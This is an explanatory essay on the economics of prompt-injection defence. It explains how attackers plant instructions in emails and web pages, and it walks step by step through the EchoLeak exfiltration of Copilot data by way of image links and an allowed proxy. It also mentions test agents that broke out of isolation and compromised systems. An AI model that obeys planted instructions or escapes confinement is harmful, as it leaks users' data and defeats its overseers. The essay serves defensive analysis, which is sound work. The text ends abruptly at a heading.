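# Why AI developers underinvest in fixing prompt injection, and what incentives would change it

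## What prompt injection is and who is involved

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, email, calendar invitation or shared document, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. Attackers mostly want private data, and sending such data to an outsider without authorisation is called exfiltration. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an AI to answer the emails that came in overnight. One of them comes from an attacker, and the AI looks up the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. This AI is an agent, a system that takes actions through tools such as browsing, sending email or running code.

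The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Some people also use it for users who trick a chatbot themselves. In the form that matters for theft, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the system directly and only leaves text where the system will read it. AI agents can also do damage without an attacker. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats that incident as a case of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

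The company that can make a model more resistant to prompt injection is often not the one that loses data in an attack. Whether this leads developers to spend too little on prevention depends first on what kind of flaw prompt injection is and who can address it.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. When an application uses a model to summarise an email, it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into one sequence. The model only predicts the next token and draws no inherent distinction between these parts, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

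Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar-looking attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An attacker types a piece of SQL into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly built site runs it as a command. Parameterised queries dependably prevent this. The programmer sets the structure of the query before the program inserts the visitor's text, so the database cannot treat that text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

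SQL injection took a long time to fade, even though it had a fix. David C says it was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and he credits a decade of breaches for the better habits that followed. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, but without an equivalent fix.

Developers label the parts of a prompt with markers that identify one stretch as the user's and another as the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses probes of a model's internal state to measure which role the model assigns to a text. The text's style affected the assigned role more than its label did. A command on a web page that reads like a user's request is represented inside the model in much the same way as a real one. Planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the success rate of attacks on leading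 models from near zero to more than half. The degree of role confusion, measured before the model had produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

Could better training remove the confusion entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot guarantee this for models that pass trusted and untrusted text through the same internal machinery. Part of the proof concerns an ideal detector that sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess where the text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate it can reach is

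P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of the two kinds of text lie, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). With TV at 0.98, the best possible detector still errs 1% of the time. The error vanishes only when nothing overlaps, and at the model's input something always does, because a word like "you" has the same representation in a developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. For the deeper layers, where context has altered each word's representation, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They add that a finite amount of training cannot cover the infinitely many ways to disguise the same text.

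The theorem rules out perfection but sets no particular limit on how rare failures can become. It also doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation from outside the model, such as an independent program that decides whether an action may go ahead. Spending money on the model therefore can't guarantee that it never fails, but may well make failures less frequent.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft a way to steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats. They named the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

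The attack began with an email, which anyone outside the company could send. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, explains that the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. It got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch injections. An ordinary spam filter had little to detect either, since the email carried no malware. A better classifier might have helped, but Ravia notes that good examples of real injections to train one on are scarce.

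Nothing more happened until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched for relevant material, and the attacker's email had a good chance of turning up because it touched on many business topics. Once retrieved, the email went into the model's prompt next to internal documents. Microsoft could have stopped the attack at this point by keeping strangers' emails out of answers about internal matters. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes this remedy but concedes that it would make the assistant sometimes miss relevant mail.

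The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, then followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information from the material it had been given and wrote it into a web address. A more resistant model would have stopped the theft here, and this was the only step where OpenAI's training could have done so.

To get the data out, the attack made Copilot include an image in its answer. The image's address carried the stolen text, so the employee's browser would send the data just by trying to load the image. Microsoft had two barriers against this. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and the researchers sent the data through it. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public documents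 and ran no tests, judge that a stricter list or a human approval step would have stopped the automatic theft, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough.

The customer had no comparable chance. Ravia knew of no administrator setting and no user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

Accounts differ on how much data the attack could expose. Ravia writes that it could leak anything in the model's context, including chat history and retrieved files. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes a leak, under certain conditions, of "limited" data that the victim could already access. That is true, but losing an employee's mailbox and shared files would be serious, and Microsoft itself rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

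A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar attack on Copilot. It needs one click on a genuine Microsoft link and again ends with an image request, but this time Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passes the request on to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this flaw too.

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this kind of theft requires an agent that can reach private data, reads content an attacker can influence, and can send information out. In EchoLeak, these were the employee's files, the email and the image request. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft but usually makes the agent less useful. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, in products from ChatGPT to Slack, and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route for sending information out. Vendors cannot do this for people who combine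 tools from different makers, where one tool reads the mail and another can post to the web.

The three conditions cover theft, but prompt injection can also do damage without leaking any secrets. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a planted email led the company's browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

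### Whether anyone can solve it

The NCSC and OpenAI both addressed this question in December 2025 and gave similar answers. David C wrote that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges misuses. Programmers can fix the classical version, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

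Two weeks later OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web, but its outlook was more hopeful. It had trained an automated attacker to find injections that work against its own browser agent, and it was retraining the agent on whatever the attacker found. The company expected this cycle to keep lowering the risk in practice, though it admitted that firm guarantees are hard to give. By March 2026 it was emphasizing containment more. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends building systems that limit the harm a successful manipulation can do, and describes relying on a model intelligent enough to resist as "not always feasible or cost-effective".

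Incentives matter because reducing the risk of prompt injection costs money. Even if nobody can eliminate that risk, it may be much higher than it needs to be.

### Who controls which defence

| Party | Who it is | In EchoLeak | Defences in its hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The company that trains the model and sells access to it | OpenAI | Training the model to ignore planted instructions; attacking it in tests |
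| Agent deployer | The organisation that connects a model to data and tools and puts the resulting agent to use | Microsoft, and partly the customer company | Filters on incoming text; limits on what the agent can read and do; approval steps; closing the ways out |
| Data owner | The person or organisation whose information the attack exposes | The customer company, its staff, and outsiders whose details sat in the files | Choosing what to share; very little else |

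Microsoft built Copilot but leaves file permissions, sensitivity labels and data loss rules to the customer, so in practice the two share the deployer's role. These settings can limit what an attacker finds, though they would not have blocked the EchoLeak email. Microsoft also tells organisations that build agents to assume that injections will happen, to grant few privileges for short periods, and to have a person confirm risky actions. A client whose contract is in an employee's mailbox cannot adjust these settings and may not know that an agent reads the mailbox.

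One firm can be both vendor and deployer. OpenAI trains the model in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, and also builds the agent that uses it. It therefore controls the training, the approval steps and the routes by which data can leave, and can't blame a supplier if they fail. The data still belongs to the users, and OpenAI advises them to stay logged out of websites where they can, give narrow instructions and check each confirmation request carefully.

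### Where the flaw lies

Who should pay for prevention depends largely on where the flaw lies, and specialists disagree about that. Thacker (2025), who earns rewards for finding such bugs, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95% of cases the real bug is what the application lets the model do. If an assistant leaks mail through an image, the developer should not have let it load images from unknown servers. If it emails a summary to a stranger, the developer should have required the user's approval. The 95% is an estimate from experience, not a count, but EchoLeak fits the description well. Microsoft (2025) similarly treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

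How people use the term "prompt injection" already affects who gets paid for reporting bugs. Thacker complains that companies reject separate reports as duplicates because each mentions prompt injection, even though the bugs need different fixes.

He does allow for exceptions, such as an AI that reviews security logs and raises alarms. An attacker could plant text in the logs that makes it overlook a break-in. Restricting the tool's actions would not help, because the harm comes from its judgement. Unless a person checks every log, which would defeat the purpose of the tool, the defence has to come from the model and any filters around it.

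*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other institutions, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents. In all of them, information flowed somewhere it should not have gone, which controls outside the model could in principle prevent. The paper acknowledges that these controls are hard to build. A phone app does a fixed job and can have fixed permissions, but an agent's job changes with every request, and turning a loosely worded request into exact permissions remains an open research problem.

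The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* holds the model's maker responsible for the problem. Users can learn to watch for phishing, which exploits human inattention, but they can't learn to avoid prompt injection, because it exploits the model's architecture. On this view, OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, who are least able to prevent it.

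The Decoder is right about the cause, but the cheapest remedy need not be in the same place. Pant and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's architecture, and their proof also implies that complete protection needs some enforced separation, which a deployer can sometimes add from outside. In EchoLeak, the deployer had several chances to stop the theft and the vendor had one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists work for both vendors and deployers, namely models that respect labels on untrusted text and external controls over what that text may authorise. But when responsibility is shared, each firm can wait for the other to act.

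Underinvestment means spending less on prevention than the amount that would minimize the combined total of prevention costs and everyone's losses. Suppose a vendor could spend $1 million on training that would prevent $3 million in thefts from other people. If it declines because it would bear almost none of those losses itself, it underinvests. A successful attack does not by itself show underinvestment, since some attacks would succeed even at the best level of spending.

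## Why the vendor's best spending level is too low

A vendor can always pay for a little more training or testing, but each extra million usually prevents less theft than the one before. The vendor stops when the next million would no longer pay for itself. If it bears few of the losses, it reaches that point while further spending would still be well worth it for society as a whole.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, warns that externalities from cyberattacks may lead private firms to underinvest in security, and describes such underinvestment as rational. Firms can therefore underinvest even when they are careful and well informed.

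### A worked example

Suppose that prompt injection against one vendor's models would cost everyone affected a total of $200 million a year if the vendor spent nothing on resistance, and that spending n million dollars a year would reduce those losses to 200/(1+n) million dollars. The figures and the curve are invented for illustration. The first million dollars of spending halves the losses, the tenth million prevents about $1.8 million of them, and the fourteenth prevents slightly less than the million it costs.

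Society as a whole wants the smallest sum of losses and spending:

L/(1+n) + n

The sum is smallest when the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of losses, which happens at n = √L − 1. With L at 200, the best spending level is $13.1 million a year, and losses of $14.1 million remain. Cutting losses further would cost more than it saved.

Now let s be the vendor's loss share, the fraction of total injection losses that the vendor itself ends up bearing, whether through compensation, refunds or lost sales. The vendor's own costs are

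sL/(1+n) + n

and they are smallest at n = √(sL) − 1. If sL is 1 or less, the vendor spends nothing at all. With a share of 5% it spends $2.2 million and leaves losses of $63.2 million. One more million would prevent another $15 million of losses, but the vendor would save only about $760,000 of that, so it keeps the million. Raising its budget all the way to $13.1 million would leave the vendor $8.5 million a year worse off and everyone else $46.6 million better off.

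| Vendor's loss share (s) | Vendor's spending ($ million) | Remaining losses ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or less | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 31.6 | 36.9 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 100% | 13.1 | 14.1 | 27.3 |

Once the vendor spends anything, the remaining losses equal √(L/s), so dividing its share of losses by four doubles them. This relationship also makes partial remedies effective. Raising the share from 5% to 20% removes about three quarters of the avoidable cost, and at 50% the total cost is within $2 million of the minimum. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on whether a real vendor's share, which contracts and law largely determine, is closer to 5% or to 50%.

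### How much depends on the curve

The curve comes from an established model of security spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In one of the two families of curves they studied, an attack succeeds with probability

v/(αz + 1)^β

where z is the spending, v is the probability of success without any extra spending, and α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Setting α and β to 1 and counting in millions gives the curve in the example, with the firm's expected loss before any spending in the place of L. Here too, a firm with little enough at stake does best to spend nothing.

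Gordon and Loeb also prove that, on both families of curves, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the losses it would expect without extra protection. With β at 1, the limit is 25%. They were considering a firm that protects itself against its own losses. A vendor that bears 5% of $200 million in expected losses expects to lose $10 million itself, so on any of these curves it would spend less than $3.7 million, however effective the spending was.

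The square root is specific to this example, but Gordon and Loeb show that the best level of spending rises with the loss at stake whenever spending has steadily diminishing returns and is worth starting at all. A firm that counts only part of the loss will therefore spend less than one that counts all of it.

The other family of curves gives weaker support to the claim that vendors underinvest. On those curves, protecting very vulnerable information becomes extremely expensive, so the best level of spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls. In one numerical example, the firm should spend nothing if an attack's initial chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. If resistance to prompt injection were that expensive, a small budget might be right for society as well as for the vendor. The claim therefore needs evidence that spending on resistance reduces losses.

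The argument holds even if prompt injection cannot be fully fixed. Gordon and Loeb assume that enough spending can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as one likes, whereas Pant and colleagues proved that training cannot guarantee separation of instructions from data. But Gordon and Loeb also check the case where some of the risk cannot be removed, and their ceiling on spending still holds. In the worked example, adding $10 million of unpreventable losses raises society's total by $10 million in every row and changes none of the spending levels.

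A more serious gap is that Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed. In their model, a firm can make attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers don't change their methods in response. An attacker who adapts to the defence can make last year's training worth much less this year. Attackers may also move to a competitor's product, so that some of the theft a vendor prevents happens elsewhere. Either effect would lower the return on a vendor's spending, and therefore the amount of spending that is best for society, but neither gives the vendor a reason to count losses it does not bear.

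### When several parties can prevent the same theft

The example has one spender. The EchoLeak theft passed through systems that OpenAI and Microsoft controlled, and the customer had a small influence on how much there was to steal. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, analyses cases in which both the injurer and the victim can take care. If the injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y, an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x, y), and society wants to minimise

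x + y + p(x, y)h

A victim who is always fully compensated has no reason to take care, and neither does an injurer who never pays. Splitting every loss in fixed proportions weakens both parties' motives, as a low s does in the example. Both will take the right amount of care only if each faces the whole loss when deciding how careful to be.

A negligence rule can give both the injurer and the victim a reason to take care, even though there is only one loss. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injurer takes reasonable care to avoid liability, and the victim takes care because they bear any loss that still occurs. Shavell also mentions a scheme in which injurers pay the state for the harm they cause while victims bear their own losses. Making a vendor liable for injection losses therefore need not remove the deployer's incentive to take care.

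The negligence solution works only if courts can tell what reasonable care is. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a negligence rule fails to control conduct that is hard to include in the legal standard, such as research and development. Finding better ways to train a model against injection is research of this kind.

An older approach would make the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident more cheaply, wholly responsible for preventing it. Shavell points out that this assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, but a vendor can never be sure that training will prevent it. The older approach still works where a deployer can cheaply block the route by which data would leave. It is much less useful for an agent that reviews security logs, where there is no such route to block.

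Timing also complicates things, because a vendor trains its model before a deployer builds on it. Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, found that liability rules lead both parties to behave well if they make the second party take proper care when, and only when, the first has done so. The "only when" condition is a problem here, because a vendor can leave weaknesses in its model if deployers will patch around them anyway.

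This is a form of free riding, or relying on someone else's effort instead of making one's own. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, separates cases by how individual efforts combine. In one case, reliability depends on the total effort. Suppose the vendor in the example bears 5% of the losses, one deployer bears 20%, and a million dollars does the same good whichever of them spends it. The deployer is willing to spend until the total reaches $5.3 million. The vendor would have stopped at $2.2 million, so it can spend nothing. Their combined spending is then $5.3 million, still far below the $13.1 million that would be best.

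In another of Varian's cases, reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes. A company that runs many agents with access to the same files is roughly in this position. An attacker can choose the worst-protected agent, so nobody gains much by being more careful than the least careful party. Reliability can also depend on the greatest single effort. EchoLeak was close to this case, because any one barrier would have stopped the theft if it had held. Each firm is then tempted to rely on another firm's barrier.

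### What customers can pay for through fees

Deployers that suffer losses should be willing to pay more for a safer model, so a vendor that bears no losses directly could still earn something from preventing them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how strong this motive is in a market with one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies, and a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. In the basic version of the economic model, the provider suffers no loss of its own.

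The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much additional safety training to pay for, and chooses how much to produce. When bargaining starts, the provider has already spent its money and cannot recover it by walking away. The fee depends on how much the firm gains from using the model and on the provider's bargaining power, so the provider collects only part of the value its safety work creates. This share plays much the same role as s in the worked example.

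The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and captures half of what each firm gains. Suppose also that only the square root of the provider's effort counts towards each firm's safety, because general training data suits a particular firm's task imperfectly. With these invented values, and as long as the firms also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but negotiating their fees separately does not lead the provider to invest more.

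Competition gives firms a reason to invest more in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because some of its gain is their loss, each firm invests more than would be best for the industry's profit. Even that may be too little, because industry profit leaves out any harm to customers that the firms do not pay for. Competition also shrinks the profits from which firms could fund safety, so it can reduce total investment.

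Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because bargaining lowers its investment while competition among the firms that use its model can raise it. Bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the gain from its work, so it invests less. Competition can make safety worth more to each firm than to the industry as a whole, and because fees reflect what the firms gain, the provider then has a reason to invest more. One round of training benefits every firm that uses the model, so with enough customers the provider may invest so much that the firms stop investing altogether. A rival provider lets customers bargain for lower fees, but in Tsoy's analysis it does not change how much the original provider invests.

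A legal minimum for safety that applies to the finished product has no effect until it exceeds what firms already achieve. Above that point, firms must add more training, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If the minimum applies to the provider's model instead, the provider meets it and the firms may cut back, but the combined safety level never falls. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation could make matters worse. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model leaving out competition among firms and bargaining over fees. Very strict rules, however, can make the provider's model unprofitable to use or drive the provider out of the market.

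Tsoy's equations also imply that, as long as firms still do some safety training of their own, a moderate rule on the provider replaces their effort with the provider's. This makes the work cheaper but does not make accidents rarer. The result follows from treating the two kinds of effort as substitutes that add up. A vendor's training and a deployer's control over outgoing data are not interchangeable in that way, so a minimum standard for models could do more against prompt injection than Tsoy's result suggests.

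Tsoy's model covers accidents, whose probability falls smoothly as the amount of training data grows. It has no attackers searching for the failures that remain. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that the AI model does not disrupt their industry, and that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. The results show how fees can weaken a vendor's motive to spend, but they are not an estimate of how much vendors spend on fixing prompt injection.

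In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator raises s by moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment does not change, because the provider charges higher fees to cover its new liability and everyone's profit stays the same. Adding liability for losses that neither side bore before raises investment if the losses are mostly preventable, but can lower it if they are mostly not, because unavoidable costs reduce the profits that pay for safety.

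The worked example and this extension are consistent because they concern different people's losses. If a vendor and a deployer change which of them pays for a loss, they can offset the change by adjusting the price in their contract. A person whose details sit in someone else's mailbox has no contract with either firm and cannot offer the vendor money for a more resistant model. Making the vendor pay for that person's loss is new liability in Tsoy's sense, and it gives the vendor an incentive to improve resistance that the fee did not already provide.

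### Reputation, large customers and vendors' own agents

Vendors also care about their reputations, which gives them more reason to spend. If every dollar stolen costs the vendor 15 cents in lost sales, a vendor whose other costs already equal 5% of victims' losses would bear a 20% share, and its spending in the worked example would rise from $2.2 million to $5.3 million. A scandal could cost a vendor more in lost business than the victims lost. If the vendor's costs were twice the victims' losses, it would spend $19 million, which is too much.

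In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell use this kind of reasoning to argue that product liability law often adds little, because firms whose products hurt customers may lose sales and many products must meet safety regulations anyway. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticized this argument, and Polinsky and Shavell replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010). Even by Polinsky and Shavell's own account, liability may be desirable for products where market forces and regulation are weak.

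According to Shavell's 2005 survey, firms take the right amount of care without any liability if customers can see how risky each firm's product is, because customers then add the expected harm to the price when they compare products. If customers know only the average risk across all firms, a firm that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it, so in Shavell's model it spends nothing on safety. Buyers of AI agents are closer to this second case, because they have little reliable information with which to compare products' resistance to injection.

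*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper published by the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar result for firms that guard their clients' data. Clients cannot observe how much a firm invests in security, and firms invest too little even though they can try to signal their investment. In that model, either a required minimum investment or a law that moves losses from clients to firms corrects the problem.

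Reputational damage may also fall on a firm other than the model's developer. The EchoLeak headlines were about Microsoft's Copilot, but the model that followed the planted instructions was OpenAI's. A customer angry enough to leave would have left Microsoft, and OpenAI would have been affected only if Microsoft had then bought less from it or demanded better terms.

Large customers have more leverage than the public because they can test a model before buying it, insist on safeguards and take their business elsewhere. This gives the vendor some reason to prevent their losses. But training a shared model protects every customer, including those who don't pay for it. Suppose ten customers each bear a tenth of the $200 million and can pay the vendor for additional training. Any one of them would pay until spending reached $3.5 million, after which none would gain by adding more on its own.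 Together they would want $13.1 million. A customer can instead pay for a safeguard that protects only its own agents, but that doesn't improve the shared model.

Vendors that sell their own agents have the clearest reason to spend more. With ChatGPT Atlas, for example, OpenAI bears the deployer's losses as well as the vendor's. Its decision to train an automated attacker against Atlas is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it. Firms that rent the same model can also benefit from the training, even if they paid nothing towards it.

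All three forces work through people who deal with the vendor or one of its customers. Users can leave, and large companies can negotiate. But an agent working for one person may read someone else's medical letter or salary details, and that other person can do neither. Shavell's analysis treats such victims as strangers to the firm. However well informed the market becomes, a model's price will reflect a stranger's loss only if the law, or a customer responsible for that loss, makes the vendor account for it.

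## What defences cost and how far developers have got

The worked example assumed a price for resistance and a curve for how much theft it prevents. Real developers publish a lot about how well their models resist prompt injection but very little about what the work costs. Defences also block some of users' tasks and require extra clicks, and these burdens don't appear in a security budget.

### Training the model

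In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and trains it on the attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker plant injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and continue with the user's request. OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red, trained through self-play with rewards for finding attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

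The work takes researchers' time and computing power, and OpenAI does not say what either costs. But it doesn't have to make the model less useful. Google DeepMind found no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model that resists injection better than Opus 5 and costs 40% less to run on typical work.

Cheap models can be resistant too. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, costs 90% less per token than its predecessor for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic tested it in coding and computer use against adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the defence. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its resistance largely matched that of the company's most advanced models. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Anthropic's larger models on a benchmark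 from the security firm Gray Swan, mostly when operating graphical interfaces. Still, a vendor that has paid to develop resistance can apparently build much of it into a low-priced model.

Training models to resist prompt injection has to continue because attackers keep changing their methods. Its early gains were modest. SecurityWeek describes a test in which a program generated attacks on an email assistant, dropped the ones that failed and refined the rest. The program succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, the hardened version.

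A model can also become more vulnerable to one kind of attack even as it improves against others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why pasted text is harder to defend against. A web page is labelled as tool output, but a pasted email is part of the user's own message, so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions only by its wording.

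### Screening, confirmation and restricted permissions

Developers also put safeguards around the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists several for Gemini, including classifiers that scan incoming content for injections, removal of suspicious web addresses, and requests for the user's confirmation.

Such layers can make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that 31.5% of attack attempts across 129 browser environments succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.5% with them.

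A classifier uses some computing power on every document it checks, but false alarms are often the bigger problem. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, one of which carries an injection, and its classifier catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The classifier will probably stop the attack, but it will also flag about 100 harmless documents. The agent can skip these and risk missing something important, or ask the user about each one, which means about 100 questions a day. The same problem arises wherever attacks are rare.

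Confirmation requests take up the user's attention and become less effective as users get used to them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were surely harmless, but someone who approves them that often is unlikely to read each one closely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how agents behaved with and without a policy telling them when to stop and ask for confirmation. The agents worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but no attacker. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and improper disclosure of data from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, it cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, while disclosure barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. A purchase is an obvious moment to ask, but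 a leak can happen in the middle of an ordinary message. The tests don't directly measure how well confirmation works against injection, where the attacker also tries to make the request look routine.

Restricting what an agent can reach sometimes saves users trouble. Anthropic found in 2025 that confining Claude Code to chosen folders and network addresses reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use, since the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless step. But someone must set the boundaries, and a task stops if it needs anything outside them. Keeping strangers' emails out of Copilot's internal answers would have had similar drawbacks.

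### Separating instructions from data: CaMeL

A more ambitious defence is designed so that even when the model confuses instructions with data, the confusion doesn't change what the agent does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such defence, Google DeepMind's CaMeL. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

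CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, which might open the user's notes, find Bob's address, find a document and send it to him. The second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name, but it has no tools, so it cannot act. Ordinary software then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before every action.

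An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without reading the notes. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The software would then block the email or ask the user, because the address came from an untrusted file and belongs to someone who has no right to the document.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% that an undefended agent completed. It also used a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

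Whether that is expensive depends on the task. If the tokens for a task cost 10 cents, CaMeL adds about 18 cents, nearly tripling the bill. That is trivial for an agent that saves a lawyer an hour, but a large increase for a free chatbot. After a 90% price cut like Haiku's, a task that needs 2.8 times the tokens would still cost less than a third of what the undefended version used to cost, provided the cheaper model can write the programs reliably.

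The lost tasks are harder to recover. The first model must plan without access to the untrusted text, so CaMeL works poorly when the next step depends on what that text contains, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests. Someone must also write the security policies and keep them up to date. The guarantee covers only actions, so a planted sentence can still make a summary false, and the agent that reviews security logs remains as exposed as before.

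### Costs that competition makes worse

A vendor can spread the cost of training over all its customers, and rivals never see it. But customers notice blocked tasks and extra clicks whenever they compare products, and a user whose agent refuses one task in twelve may switch to an agent that refuses none.

The vendor then loses more than society does. Suppose a safeguard causes $10 worth of annoyance to a customer who brings in $100 of profit a year, and the customer switches to a competitor. The vendor loses $100, but most of that moves to another firm. A vendor may therefore reject a safeguard that is worthwhile overall, even if it bears all injection losses, so raising its loss share, s, would not fully correct the problem. A rule that applied to all competitors could, because customers could not avoid the safeguard by switching.

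A company that delays a release to wait for a better defence also gives its competitors time to win customers, and most of those customers can't tell whether the wait made the product safer. In August 2025, Anthropic limited its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers while it worked on prompt injection. In its tests, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. OpenAI released its Atlas browser that October.

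### How often attacks succeed now

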